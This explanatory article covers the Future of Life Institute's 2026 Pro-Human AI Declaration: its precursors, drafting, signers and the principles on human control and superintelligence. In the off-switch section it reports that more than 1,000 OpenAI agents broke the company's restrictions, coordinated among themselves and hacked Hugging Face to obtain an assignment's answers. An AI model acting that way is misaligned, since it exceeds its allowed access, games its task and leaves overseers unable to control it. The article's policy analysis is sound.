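# The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026

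## What the Pro-Human AI Declaration is and what came before it

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is a statement of 33 principles on how companies and governments should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released it on 4 March 2026 with a coalition of conservative and progressive groups, labour unions, faith organisations and AI researchers. Its principles have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them. Chase Hardin wrote in FLI's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), that the purpose was "to define the principles underpinning the growing pro-human movement".

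*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) begins with a preamble in which FLI describes two paths. The first is a "race to replace", in which AI takes over from people as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions, while power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. An example would be a lonely teenager giving up on friends and confiding in a chatbot instead. On the second path, "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" extend what people can do and leave them in charge. A program that helps a doctor read scans, with the doctor still making the diagnosis, would be such a tool.

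Those cases are easy to classify. A program that drafts legal letters is harder, because it makes a lawyer more productive but may also put a paralegal out of work. It fits both paths, and the preamble gives no test for choosing between them. In the preamble, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also describes an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. FLI's PDF of the Declaration (2026) links to "The Merge", a blog post by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, presumably as an example of that fringe.

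The principles fall under five themes: Keeping Humans in Charge (seven principles), Avoiding Concentration of Power (six), Protecting the Human Experience (seven), Human Agency and Liberty (six), and Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies (seven). That makes 33, although the news agency AFP reported 34 in a story Dawn published as *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Each principle has a short title and a sentence or two of text. Some are concrete enough to draft a law from, such as the one requiring labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work. Others are more aspirational, such as the call for AI development to create "authentic value".

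### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Superintelligence, one of two technical ideas that recur in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) statements from 2017 onwards, means AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all mental tasks. A single system that could outdo the best biologists at research, the best generals at planning and the best lawyers at argument would qualify, but a chess engine that beats every human player doesn't, because it can only play chess. Definitions vary, however. The preface to FLI's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* describes a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their 2026 bill in the US Congress, sets a much lower threshold, covering AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains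 or tasks", so the bill could ban a system years before it met FLI's description.

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Suppose a company's model writes better training software than the company's engineers do. The company uses that software to train a second model, which is a better programmer and improves the software again for a third. If each round also takes less time than the last, capabilities could climb faster than anyone can test them, and the people nominally in charge would understand less of the process at each step. A company might reach superintelligence this way without having settled how to control it, which is why FLI tends to write about recursive self-improvement and superintelligence together.

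### The Future of Life Institute and its money

Five people founded FLI in March 2014. Two of them, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, speak for the Declaration. Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chairs FLI, and Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, runs it. The other founders were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI researcher; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. FLI aims to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme risks. It has also worked on nuclear and autonomous weapons, but most of its public effort goes to AI.

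Elon Musk funded FLI's early work with $10 million in 2015, GeekWire reported in 2017. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks advocacy groups. FLI turned most of the gift into an endowment and has funded its work from that since. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* records spending of about $17 million in 2024, against $85,000 of income from individual and new donors. The current edition, which draws on audited accounts, records spending of $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to charities and $5.8 million for media and outreach.

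FLI takes no money from governments, large technology companies or anyone trying to build AI with general human-level ability, so it can attack the AI industry without losing a funder. It also doesn't need a broad base of members or donors. A board of five directors oversees its positions. Buterin has no role in its decisions, and by March 2026 he was unhappy with some of them. CoinDesk (2026) reported that, before going public, he had complained to FLI several times that it had moved away from the approach he believed in. But he said the Declaration had "heartened" him. AFP noted in its story on the launch that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House regard FLI's work as "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

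### The Asilomar principles of 2017

FLI had been collecting signatures for a decade before the Declaration. Its first long list of principles came out of a January 2017 conference of AI researchers from universities and companies at Asilomar, in California. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 23 entries: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. More than 800 people had signed by the time of GeekWire's report, and the count later reached 5,720. Prominent AI developers signed, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind; Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI; and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook.

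FLI carried several of the Asilomar principles over into the Declaration nine years later, some of them almost word for word.

| Subject | Asilomar principles, 2017 | Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI | The same clause, under the title "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable" |
| Failures | If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why | The same, and also who is responsible |
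| Prosperity | Share the economic prosperity from AI broadly, for the good of all humanity | Share both the benefits and the prosperity broadly |
| Self-improvement | Strict safety and control measures for systems that recursively self-improve | No systems whose design lets them self-improve autonomously |
| Superintelligence | Develop it only for widely shared ideals and the benefit of all humanity | Prohibit it until scientists agree it can be safe and the public supports it |

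The demand changes in the last two rows. The 2017 signers accepted that somebody might build superintelligence and asked that it serve everyone. The head of an AI laboratory could sign that and keep working, which is probably part of why some did. The Pro-Human AI Declaration asks the same people to stop.

One of the Asilomar principles holds that advanced AI calls for planning and care in proportion to its importance. Six years after Asilomar, FLI quoted that principle in its next major letter and added that this level of planning "is not happening".

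### The pause letter of 2023

That letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, eight days earlier. FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. If the laboratories could not agree quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

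By the time the press reported on the letter a week later, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total eventually reached 31,810. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, fully supported the pause. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, signed although he doubted that a six-month pause was the best idea.

The pause was supposed to be verifiable, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify it. This was a serious gap because training happens inside private data centres. A laboratory that stopped would have risked falling behind its rivals without being able to see whether they had stopped too.

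No pause followed, and Musk went on to found his own AI company, xAI. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* (2025) judged that the letter had no impact on the pace of the industry. FLI could point to more results in politics. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. All of these came after the letter, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming politicians at the same time, so it's hard to say how much of this was due to FLI. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said more bluntly on the same page, "No new laws have passed."

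In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading laboratories did sign this one, among them Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It was short enough for Meyer (2023) to print in full in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, whereas the pause letter had to be excerpted. The statement did not commit its signers to any specific action, and it set no date and no limit on what they could train.

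Researchers who study the present harms of AI had a different complaint about the pause letter. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a paper that FLI cited in the letter, objected that it rested on questionable assumptions about the future and that ignoring active harms was a privilege. Her criticism was somewhat unfair, since FLI did raise propaganda, lost jobs and liability for harm, but she was right about the letter's emphasis, because its main demand was a pause in training more powerful models.

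### The Statement on Superintelligence of 2025

On 22 October 2025 FLI tried again with a much shorter text. The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Unlike the six-month pause proposed earlier, the prohibition had no fixed end date, and it put the burden of proof on developers.

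Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the text, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a generous reading, since the text calls for a "prohibition". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as a ban.

The mix of signatories was new for FLI. The launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of computing's Turing Award, alongside Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. (FLI's website now dates the release five months late.) Prince Harry also signed, as did a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and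 Walter Kim. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The number of signatures passed 50,000 within weeks and later reached 134,015.

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that took up the idea, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its ban would be permanent, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, whereas FLI's signers had asked for a conditional one. The bill had not become law by December 2026. The order of events is consistent with FLI having made the bill more likely, but doesn't prove it.

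### What was new in 2026

At the launch of the Declaration, Tegmark told AFP that this was the first time such a broad coalition had endorsed a clear alternative. A similarly broad group had signed the Statement on Superintelligence less than five months before, including Bannon, Rice, Moore, Kim, Bengio, Russell and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck.

The larger change was in who signed. FLI's release for the 2025 statement lists famous individuals. Its release for the Declaration puts organisations first, most of them from civil society: the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the consumer group Public Citizen and Progressive Democrats of America. AI researchers still appear, but less prominently, and no developer of leading AI models is among the organisations. A teachers'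 union has members, local branches and lobbyists, so it can keep pressing a demand long after the news coverage of a celebrity's signature has ended.

The agenda grew to match, and the ban on superintelligence, which was the whole of the 2025 statement, is now one of 33 principles. Others address children's attachment to chatbots, addictive design, monopolies, government bailouts, personal data, legal rights for AI systems, and prison terms or other criminal penalties for executives. Many of these concern harms that critics such as Mitchell had accused FLI of neglecting, and they give a pastor or a union official a reason to sign regardless of their views on superintelligence.

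Few organisations will agree with every line of a list this long, and FLI allowed for that in the wording. FLI signed the preamble alone, and the signers agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. A union or church that signed therefore doesn't necessarily support any particular principle.

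## How the text was drafted and ratified in New Orleans

FLI assembled the coalition and the text at the same time, through a series of private meetings. The earliest on record took place in Manhattan. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), a report for the technology site The Verge, describes it as a proof of concept, presumably because FLI wanted to see whether people with such different politics could agree on anything before inviting many more. There were also several in-person drafting workshops, and the Manhattan meeting may have been one of them. In January 2026, about 90 people gathered at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to ratify the result.

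Nguyen's article in The Verge puts the New Orleans meeting in "early January". FLI's PDF of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and its web page for participants both give the dates as 26–28 January. FLI organised the event and is unlikely to have printed the wrong dates twice, so The Verge's date is probably a few weeks too early.

It's harder to establish how much of the text existed before anyone reached New Orleans. In the press release, Hardin wrote that the coalition drafted the Declaration at the workshops and finalised it after the ratification meeting. NBC News gave the same order of events in *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026). It named the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America among the drafters, with FLI convening them and running the process. (NBC's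 reporter was on a fellowship from a journalism centre that has taken money from FLI. The outlet disclosed this and added that neither organisation had any input into its reporting.)

In *Keep the Future Human*, a post on the G20 Interfaith Forum's blog, the forum's communications director, Richardson, gives the New Orleans meeting a larger role in the drafting. She describes Anthony Aguirre opening the conference by asking participants to identify shared principles and have a declaration ready by the end. The accounts are compatible if participants arrived to find a draft and spent the meeting revising it. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, helped draft the text and talked with Max Tegmark at length over several months but couldn't get to New Orleans, so at least some of the work must have happened elsewhere.

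### What the participants discussed

Aguirre began by telling the room that 95% of Democrats and Republicans alike want AI regulated. Richardson doesn't give a source for the figure. Aguirre then made the preamble's argument about a race to replace people. He described the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, as a race to replace labour, and the race to superintelligence as a race for power. So FLI had framed the discussion before anyone else spoke.

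Richardson groups the rest of the conference under three questions, which closely match three of the Declaration's five themes. Participants asked whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, whether it would erode human dignity, and whether people would keep their freedom and privacy. None of the questions matches the other two themes, human control and the accountability of companies. Those themes may have come mostly from the earlier workshops, or Richardson may have left some sessions out.

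Some of the ideas she records were much more ambitious than anything in the final text. Participants compared the internet to feudalism, with a few platforms as "digital manor houses" living off other people's data, and thought the digital age might need its own Magna Carta. They worried that AI was drawing money away from biotechnology, and they wanted to revive manufacturing. None of this is in the 33 principles. They also wanted to treat privacy as a collective responsibility, whereas the Declaration gives each person rights to see, correct and delete their own data. The narrower text is roughly what one would expect when both union officials and conservative academics had to accept it, since many people can support a right to delete their data without agreeing on who should own the data economy.

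Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's show War Room, attended and was surprised by how quickly people agreed. He told Nguyen they had settled that companies shouldn't profit from children's emotional attachment to AI, that AI shouldn't get legal personhood, and that AI alone shouldn't control lethal autonomous weapons. The Declaration has principles on children and on personhood, but the only weapons it mentions are weapons of mass destruction, which is narrower than the agreement Allen remembered. Its general principles on human control are the most that would cover a drone that picks its own targets.

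Allen also told NBC News that the Declaration was "the product of painstaking consensus" among people who had thought about the dangers of AI for years. This doesn't quite fit his surprise at how fast things went. Perhaps the topics were easy to agree on and the wording took longer.

### Secrecy and the 94% vote

The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it or who else was there. They can still talk about their own part, and both Allen and Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America, have done so.

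FLI was more secretive than the rule requires. According to Nguyen, none of the guests knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. This probably helped attendance. A conservative commentator who learned a week ahead that he'd be sitting with the people who drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president might have decided not to come, or his audience might have pressured him not to.

The participants came from unions, churches, civil-liberties and privacy groups, conservative and progressive policy organisations, parents' and youth groups, charitable foundations, universities and AI safety nonprofits. At least a dozen worked for FLI. Some came from organisations that never signed the Declaration, including civil-liberties and conservative policy groups.

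Nguyen reports that even the least popular position in the Declaration had the approval of 94% of attendees. If all 90 or so people voted, about five of them withheld their support from it. That is a remarkable level of agreement for such a group, but there are several reasons to be careful with the figure:

- Nguyen doesn't identify the position or describe how the vote worked, and the secrecy of the meeting makes it hard for anyone outside to check.
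- The figure covers only positions that ended up in the Declaration. If participants threw out a proposal that had 60% support, it wouldn't show up here.
- The participants Nguyen spoke to said that Tegmark had invited them. He had little reason to invite people who were happy with the AI industry.
- Some of the voters may have been FLI's own staff.

The vote is therefore weak evidence about what conservatives and progressives in general think. It's better evidence that FLI had found a text this group could accept, which was the purpose of the meeting. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that a roomful of civil society groups can wrongly believe it speaks for the public, and that FLI had to test the principles on "real people". FLI did this with an opinion poll in February.

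### Why FLI left out the AI companies

Sam Altman and people from Google, Apple and Intel had supported the Asilomar principles, but in 2026 FLI invited none of the large AI companies. Javorsky called this "a very deliberate design choice". She said she had watched corporate interests become the dominant view at other events on AI and society, "just by nature of their size and weight and funding capabilities".

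Aguirre gave Nguyen a more political explanation. FLI's former colleagues now ran corporations that put beating their rivals to artificial general intelligence and satisfying shareholders ahead of safety. He thought only the US government could have meaningfully controlled them, and it had taken their side. He didn't see the Declaration as a second attempt at Asilomar.

Javorsky's worry seems reasonable. A company that employs many of the experts and pays for much of the research can steer a discussion without anybody behaving badly. A teacher who has never trained an AI model is likely to defer to an engineer who says a rule won't work.

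Engineers' objections are sometimes valid. The Declaration includes a right to delete personal data from AI training sets, for example, and a developer would probably have asked what should happen to a model that has already learned from the data. FLI's guests had some technical knowledge, since they included academic computer scientists, AI safety researchers and a couple of people who run small AI firms, but none of them could commit a leading developer to anything. This may not have mattered much, since several people who endorsed the Asilomar principles went on to run the companies that FLI now wants to restrain, but it leaves the Declaration almost entirely dependent on legislators.

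FLI also had some of the advantages that Javorsky saw in companies. It chose the guests, wrote the preamble and opened the meeting, and it probably has more money than most of the groups that attended. The participants could still reject its proposals, and perhaps they did, but they were working from FLI's description of the problem.

### Thirty-three principles or thirty-four

The web page that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made for the participants contains a version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* that lists one principle twice. "Capability Honesty", which says that AI companies must be honest about what their systems can and can't do, appears in identical words under Keeping Humans in Charge and under Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies. With the duplicate, the five themes on that page have seven, six, seven, six and eight entries, or 34 in total. In the final text,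 FLI kept the principle only under Keeping Humans in Charge, which leaves 33, the number given in the press release and in FLI's March 2026 newsletter, *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*

The duplicate is probably why AFP reported 34 principles in the story that Dawn published. AFP may have worked from an advance copy that still had the duplicate. This is a guess, because AFP didn't explain its number and could have miscounted. A small problem with the guess is that FLI repeated the whole theme on concentration of power at the end of the participants' page, so a reporter who counted every entry there would have reached 40.

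Apart from the duplicates, the principles on the participants' page match the published ones almost word for word. Either the coalition changed very little after New Orleans, or FLI updated the page to include the later changes.

### Who signed at the launch

More than 40 organisations and over 100 individuals backed the Declaration at its release. The labour signers included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute as well as the teachers' and actors' unions. (The Verge, relying on information from FLI, first named the AFL-CIO itself and later corrected this.) The faith groups included the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Bannon and Beck signed, as they had in 2025, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader signed from the left. Many of the other signers were parents' groups, AI researchers and a few business figures, such as Richard Branson.

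Weingarten came to the Declaration through her work on AI in schools. The AFT already had what she called "common sense guardrails" for using AI in classrooms, and when she talked to Tegmark, she found FLI's views remarkably close to them. She also thought the government was putting business ahead of society.

Michael Toscano, who directs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, gave a conservative reason. In a statement that Hardin included in the press release, he said that AI should work for the family, the American worker and the common good. He accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Toscano's complaint resembles the preamble's line about an "influential fringe". His criticism of the government is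 notable because a Republican administration was in office.

Minsky's reasons were economic and psychological. He told Nguyen that Altman and Musk were flippant about serious threats to communities, including the mental decline of a population that increasingly lives online and the "continual economic maldistribution of wealth", and that they were no longer troubled by the risk to humanity's existence. He also couldn't foresee any opposition to the Declaration from the left or right, which was too optimistic, since people in the White House were already dismissing FLI's work as doomerism.

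Allen, by then a senior fellow at the advocacy group Humans First, thought the issue had little to do with party. He compared AI to poison in the water supply or drugs in schools, which most people oppose whatever their politics. He thought the partisan labels people give AI models, such as right-wing for Musk's Grok and "woke" for Anthropic's Claude, were meaningless. He told NBC News that the signers ranged from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "a few of us quasi-Luddites".

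These people mostly blame the same companies but don't all want the same things from them. Under "Shared Prosperity", for example, the signers agree that the benefits of AI should be "shared broadly". Minsky could read that as a case for redistributing wealth and Toscano as a case for jobs that support a family, so both could sign and still disagree over a tax bill.

FLI's leaders also described their main concern, superintelligence, in terms that suited the coalition. Tegmark told AFP, in the story Dawn carried, that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job". An AI researcher might worry about superintelligence because nobody knows how to control it, but a union official can worry about the loss of jobs without having a view on control.

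### What a signature meant

Signers need only agree with the "spirit" of the principles, according to FLI's PDF. The obvious objection is that this commits them to little. Suppose a senator proposes prison terms for executives whose chatbots harm children, which one of the principles supports. A think tank that signed the Declaration could oppose the bill and truthfully explain that it had agreed only with the spirit, so the senator can't assume that everyone who signed supports the bill.

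The Project Liberty Institute, a technology-policy organisation, wrote in a note beside its name on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* that it strongly supports the "animating vision" but thinks some provisions on liability and on competition between AI companies "will need elaboration". These are among the subjects on which legislators would most want to know the coalition's views. Most of the other organisations signed without a comment, so the list doesn't show which of them have similar doubts.

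Some of the best-known signers also signed only as individuals. Walter Kim is president of the National Association of Evangelicals, but the association isn't among the organisations listed on the website. The same is true of Mike Kubzansky, chief executive of the philanthropic group Omidyar Network.

By December 2026 the website lacked both the sentence about the spirit of the principles and FLI's signature under the preamble. A visitor who read only that page could easily conclude that every signer endorses every word, including the preamble that FLI wrote. The PDF is the better guide to what the launch signers agreed to.

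Weingarten defended a loose agreement as a way to put more pressure on lawmakers. The AFT could have pressed for child safety on its own, she told Nguyen, but its influence was limited. Lawmakers would get nervous if it joined other unions, religious organisations and some allies from the other party. She thought such a coalition began with a statement of principles. In New Orleans, Javorsky repeatedly heard a related argument, that people would not get to debate their other disagreements unless they got AI right first.

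Allen expected something different from the text. He had told the meeting that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement", however much money or media they put into it, and that the most anyone could do was inspire one. If he's right, a founding document should set a tone and leave the details to others. He also thought that everyone, including his ideological opponents, should have some say over AI, and a strict text would have kept many of them out.

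The objection also overlooks the trouble that signing can cause, whatever the text says. The leader of a progressive group who appears on a list with Bannon will have to explain it to the members, and an evangelical leader may have to do the same about Nader. People don't usually take on that kind of trouble without a reason, so a signature is decent evidence that someone was willing to work with political opponents on AI, but poor evidence of what they think about any one principle. For Weingarten's plan to work, the signers also have to support the same bills, and a lawmaker who doubts that they will has little reason to be nervous.

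## Human control and the ban on superintelligence

Keeping Humans in Charge, the first of the five themes, covers the subject FLI has campaigned on longest. One of the theme's seven principles would ban developing superintelligence, and another would ban designing AI with certain dangerous abilities. The other five set rules for systems that would stay legal.

### What a developer would have to do

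"Human Control Is Non-Negotiable" is the broadest of the seven. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* says humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Developers would presumably have to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to stay within the tasks they are given. An agent asked to buy a plane ticket could do so, but it couldn't also cancel the user's hotel booking after finding a cheaper hotel. It's less clear how this applies when a decision affects someone other than the person who delegates it. If a bank lets AI decide on loans, its managers have chosen to delegate but its applicants haven't, and FLI doesn't say whose choice counts.

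Under "Meaningful Human Control", people should also have the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override" AI systems. A hospital employee who may overrule an AI system but has four seconds to check each decision has the authority but not the capacity. A developer would therefore have to supply readable explanations and a way to slow the system down. "Understand" is the most demanding requirement, because nobody can yet fully explain why a large model gives one answer and not another. A strict reading would rule out every leading model on the market. If operators need only understand what a system is doing well enough to correct or stop it, many products could pass.

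"Off-Switch" would require developers of powerful systems to let human operators shut those systems down promptly. This is easy enough for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't shut down the copies, though each person running one can. Whether that meets the requirement depends on who counts as an operator.

A more basic problem is that developers may not know when an off-switch is needed, as an incident at OpenAI showed. In July 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the public learned that more than 1,000 of the company's agents had found their own way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break OpenAI's restrictions. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders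 floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. In practice, developers would also need constant monitoring, which the principle doesn't mention.

Under "Capability Honesty", a company couldn't sell a chatbot as a reliable maths tutor if its own tests showed frequent mistakes, and it couldn't understate the chatbot's ability to hack. But a company can only be honest about abilities it has discovered, and OpenAI evidently hadn't foreseen what its agents would do.

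The declaration's "Independent Oversight" provision applies to highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious", and the review would have to happen before development starts. Reviewers can't test a system that hasn't been built, so they would have to judge the developer's plan: how much computing power it will use, how it will train the model, what it expects the model to be able to do and how it will contain it. Reviewers would need "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override", and the declaration explicitly rejects industry self-regulation. The provision's weak point is that if developers decide for themselves whether controllability is obvious, the most overconfident ones will never submit anything for review. Legislators could fix this by requiring review of every system above a set level of computing power.

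### The two conditions for lifting the ban

"No Superintelligence Race" would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The wording closely follows FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, but uses "can" where the 2025 statement used "will".

Suppose researchers discover a training method that reliably produces a controllable superintelligence but triples the cost. Most of them would then agree that it can be done safely, but they might still doubt that companies in a race would pay for the method. In that case, the 2025 prohibition would stay in place, whereas the 2026 one would lift if the public also approved. The Declaration is therefore slightly weaker than the 2025 statement on this point, perhaps unintentionally. "Independent Oversight" would partly compensate,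 because reviewers could turn down a company that skipped the safer method.

FLI doesn't say who would measure the scientific consensus. A government could ask a national academy of sciences, survey AI researchers or help set up an international panel like the one on climate change, and each might give a different answer. A survey would need a threshold for consensus. A company that wants to start building might consider 70% agreement broad, but people who have heard the other 30% predict a catastrophe might not. The survey would also need a list of people to ask, and many of the researchers who know most about leading models work for the companies that would build a superintelligence. Including them risks bias, but excluding them would lose much of the expertise.

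The scientists would also be judging a system that doesn't exist yet, mostly from experiments with weaker ones. If methods that control weak systems can fail on strong ones, careful scientists may never reach a consensus, which would make the conditional ban permanent in practice. Some signers would probably be happy with that.

Public buy-in is easier to measure but harder to define. In FLI's poll, 69% of likely US voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe, which suggests that buy-in doesn't currently exist. But poll answers depend on the question, and a legislature might prefer to rely on an election or a referendum. It's also unclear which public FLI means. A superintelligence built in California would affect people in Kenya, who have no vote in the United States.

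Because the ban lifts only when both conditions hold, voters could keep it in place for reasons unrelated to safety. Even if researchers unanimously agreed that a system was controllable, the public could refuse it because it would take everyone's jobs. This power to refuse goes well beyond Stuart Russell's description of the 2025 text as a demand for adequate safety measures. It may also explain why the principle appeals to unions and churches, whose members have little to contribute to a debate about control methods but a lot to lose.

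A regulator also has to recognise superintelligence before anyone has finished building it. When companies begin training a model, they don't know exactly what it will be able to do, so the law would need a stand-in for capability, such as the amount of computing power or the previous model's scores. FLI's 2023 pause letter set a crude but usable limit of nothing more powerful than GPT-4. The Declaration sets no limit and doesn't define superintelligence.

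### Assisted and autonomous self-improvement

"No Reckless Architectures" would directly forbid developers from designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist being shut down or control weapons of mass destruction. The weapons clause is the easiest to apply, since it plainly forbids a system that could launch nuclear missiles by itself. The self-replication clause is harder to apply because an agent may start copies of itself to split up a large job. The signers presumably object to AI that copies itself onto machines where nobody wants it, but their wording covers both kinds of copying.

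Developers could also use the word "designed" as a loophole. A model that learns during training to finish its tasks whatever happens might resist shutdown even though nobody designed it to. Sanders and Casar avoid this problem in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders's office says would ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", regardless of what the developer intended.

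The ban on autonomous self-improvement is the hardest to reconcile with what companies already do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says AI writes 80% of the company's code. More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, and some researchers suspect that talk of self-improvement is a sales pitch. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote in a post quoted by Scientific American that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". But in November the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*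 (2026). That finding is hard to dismiss as hype, even though humans still take part in the work.

In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) describes three stages in the automation of AI development. At first, humans design the experiments and write the code with some help from AI. Later, AI does most of that work while humans supervise. Finally, AI designs, trains and tests its own successor without human involvement. Parekh thinks the industry is at the second stage. The Declaration clearly permits the first stage and forbids the last, so a regulator would have to draw the line somewhere in the second.

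Limiting the share of code that AI writes won't work, because Anthropic would already exceed even a 50% limit. Requiring a person to approve each change doesn't help much either, because the system can still more or less improve itself. Suppose an AI system tries 500 changes to a training program overnight and keeps the best 20. In the morning an engineer approves all 20 because the test scores went up, without being able to explain why any of them helps.

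Reading the principle together with "Meaningful Human Control" gives a better test. Improvement is assisted if people understand the changes and the next round can't begin without their agreement; otherwise it is autonomous. The engineer would pass if she studied the 20 changes before approving them. The signers haven't adopted this test, but it fits what they wrote. Most work at the leading companies might pass it today, although an engineer who ships eight times as much code has far less time to study each piece.

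This would be stricter than the line Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has in mind. He reserves the term "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) for AI that builds successor after successor "without any human intervention and understanding" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Under a literal reading of that definition, a company could avoid ever reaching full RSI by keeping one engineer involved, even if that engineer didn't understand the process.

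The Declaration's principle on self-improvement has a loophole. A company could argue that a model that trains its successor is improving a different system, not itself. The signers are mainly worried about successors, so a law based on the principle would have to mention them.

### How the proposals of autumn 2026 compare

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Amodei called for a slowdown nine days later, and on 30 November he published a follow-up with rules he wants Congress to pass for companies at or near the frontier. OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits the same day. All of these proposals would restrict some AI development, but the restrictions would start and end in very different circumstances.

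| Proposal | Trigger | Enforcer | Condition for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration: ban on superintelligence | Developing superintelligence, which FLI leaves undefined | None named | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in |
| Sanders–Casar bill: permanent ban | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | A new cabinet-level agency | None |
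| Sanders–Casar bill: pause | Advanced AI development | Penalties in the bill | A new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and reviews |
| Amodei: waiting period | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | A "qualified agency", which could extend the wait | 60 to 90 days pass, at least initially |
| Amodei: capability thresholds | A model whose safety and security haven't kept up with its capabilities | Federal law, alongside government or licensed testers | Safety and security catch up |
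| Altman and Brockman: capability limits | A model reaches an agreed level relative to people | None named | The developer shows sufficient safeguards |

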